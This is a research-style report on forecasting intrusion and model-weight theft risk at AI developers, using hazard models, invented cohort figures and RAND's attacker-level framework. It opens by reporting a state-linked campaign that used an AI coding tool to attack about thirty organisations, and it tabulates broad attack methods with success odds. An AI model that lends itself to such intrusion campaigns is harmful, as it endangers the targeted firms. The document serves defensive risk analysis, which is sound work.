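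**AI is changing what attackers and defenders can do.** In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which a group it believes was Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude Code, its coding tool, against about thirty targets, including large technology companies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic (2026) later reported that every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, had adopted the same way of operating. Defenders use AI as well, but ekr (2026), in a working draft on AI security policy, judges that attackers currently have the advantage.

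A baseline that varies with calendar time can account for a change that affects all firms equally. If AI doubles every firm's hazard, the reference rate rises from 4 to 8 percent and the developer's from 24 to 48 percent, so the developer's rate is still six times the reference rate. If AI mainly makes ordinary firms easier to attack, the reference rate may double while the developer's stays at 24 percent. A model that updates only the baseline would then predict 48 percent for the developer, twice the true rate.

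**Most known incidents are the work of criminals.** This is the most serious objection to applying the model to a developer worried about states. The US research organization RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Many of the national security experts among them said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND warns that an analysis of detected operations will underestimate how feasible and frequent advanced attacks are.

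Combining criminals and states can also distort the extrapolation. Suppose states account for 0.6 percentage points of the 4 percent reference rate and criminals for 3.4, and each point of strategic value multiplies the state hazard by 10 but the criminal hazard by only 1.8. The first point then multiplies the combined hazard by about 3, so the single-ratio model fits the reference cohort well. But for a large developer that scores 2, the state hazard is 120 percent a year and the criminal hazard is 22 percent. The total of 142 percent is about twice the 72 percent that the single-ratio model predicts.

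For state operations, expert judgment is probably a better starting point than the cohort. An analyst could fit separate hazards for state and other attackers, but if states caused 15 percent of the cohort's 25 events, there would be only about four events from which to estimate the state ratio. The estimate would then be uncertain by a factor of more than ten either way.

### RAND's attacker-by-attacker assessment

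RAND's report on the theft of model weights divides attackers' operations into five levels of capability and lists 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to military takeover. The fourth level, a standard operation by a leading state agency, is roughly equivalent to 100 experienced people working for a year with up to $10 million. The fifth, a state's top-priority operation, is closer to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion.

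For each combination, RAND scores the chance that one operation succeeds. The table gives the probabilities that these scores represent for four of the methods. A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor has not yet found or fixed, and an air-gapped network has no connection to the outside.

| Method | Amateurs | Professional opportunists | Crime syndicates or insiders | Standard state operations | Top-priority state operations |
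|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking people) | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and using a zero-day | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribes and cooperation | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Reaching an air-gapped network | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

These probabilities apply to a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security, and success means getting closer to the weights, not taking them. They are therefore not annual chances of theft. Multiplying the scores for several steps would not give the chance of a theft either, because each score already allows for whether the attacker can manage the steps that must come first. The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed more about states than about less capable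 attackers.

To turn an assessment like this into a hazard, the analyst needs the number of operations per year against a given developer:

hazard = operations per year × chance that each succeeds.

If a developer faced one operation every three years, each with a 70 percent chance of success, its hazard would be about 23 percent a year. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 standard state operations a year, but it does not estimate how many they direct at any one company. With 100 operations a year by one state, a developer would face one every three years if one in 300 targeted it, and more than three a year if one in 30 did.

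RAND also defines five security levels, each of which should probably stop the matching level of attacker. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that places both companies at or just below level 3, the level for crime syndicates and insiders. Anthropic disputed the report's description of the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's own August report says that its protections do not cover state attackers with new chains of zero-days, and that no frontier developer meets that standard.

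This assessment is useful even without a rate because it covers risks that no public firm-level covariate measures. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND research, gives the example of 50 employees who can all read the weights. Even if each has only a 2 percent chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one does is almost two-thirds. The calculation assumes that the employees act independently, and it specifies no time period, so it does not give an annual rate. It shows why reducing the number of people with access matters. A model based on size, sector and strategic value would leave that number out.

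Suppose half of the firms in the invented cohort are large and, independently, a fifth have high strategic value. A pooled rate would then estimate the average firm's hazard, which is 4% × 1.5 × 1.4, or 8.4 percent a year. With 25 events, the 95 percent limits are about 5.7 and 12.4 percent. These are much narrower than the limits for the developer, but they apply to the average firm in the cohort. If the developer's true rate is about 14 percent, the pooled rate and the transferred prediction of 24 percent are wrong by the same factor. If the true rate is higher, the transferred prediction is closer.

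| Method | What it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate | How often firms in this group have a first known compromise | Whether an AI developer is like the average firm |
| Transferred hazard model | What rate a firm with the developer's characteristics would have if the cohort's pattern held | Whether the pattern holds for AI developers, and how many compromises stay hidden |
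| RAND's assessment | Which attackers could probably succeed, and what security would stop them | How often those attackers try |

A developer can reasonably start with the transferred model when budgeting for ordinary intrusions, but should start with RAND's framework when deciding how to protect its weights from a foreign intelligence agency, because the model has almost no data on such operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing news reports about Meta and Mistral, though a leak can happen without an intrusion.

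### Reporting the result

The published result should be a range with its conditions attached. For the invented developer with a strategic value score of 1, a fair summary would be:

*The model predicts a hazard of 24 percent a year for a first known intrusion into internal systems, with limits of 9 and 64 percent, or an annual chance of 21 percent (9 to 47). These limits cover only the uncertainty about strategic value. The estimate comes from 25 events in about 300 firm-years at technology, semiconductor and defense firms, whose pooled rate was 8.4 percent. It assumes that intrusions at AI developers become known as often as intrusions at those firms.*

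The analyst should also report results under other assumptions about detection and strategic value, alongside the developers' own events and firm-years. If the developer falls outside the cohort's range, the analyst should state by how much and include at least one forecast in which the effect of strategic value levels off. When the limits are as wide as 10 to 511 percent, it is better not to publish a central figure.

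Every number should appear with the rule for what counts as an event, since readers may otherwise mistake a rate of intrusions for a rate of model weight theft. The forecast should also expire, probably after a year at most, and should be redone sooner after a major change in attackers' tools or the developer's security.
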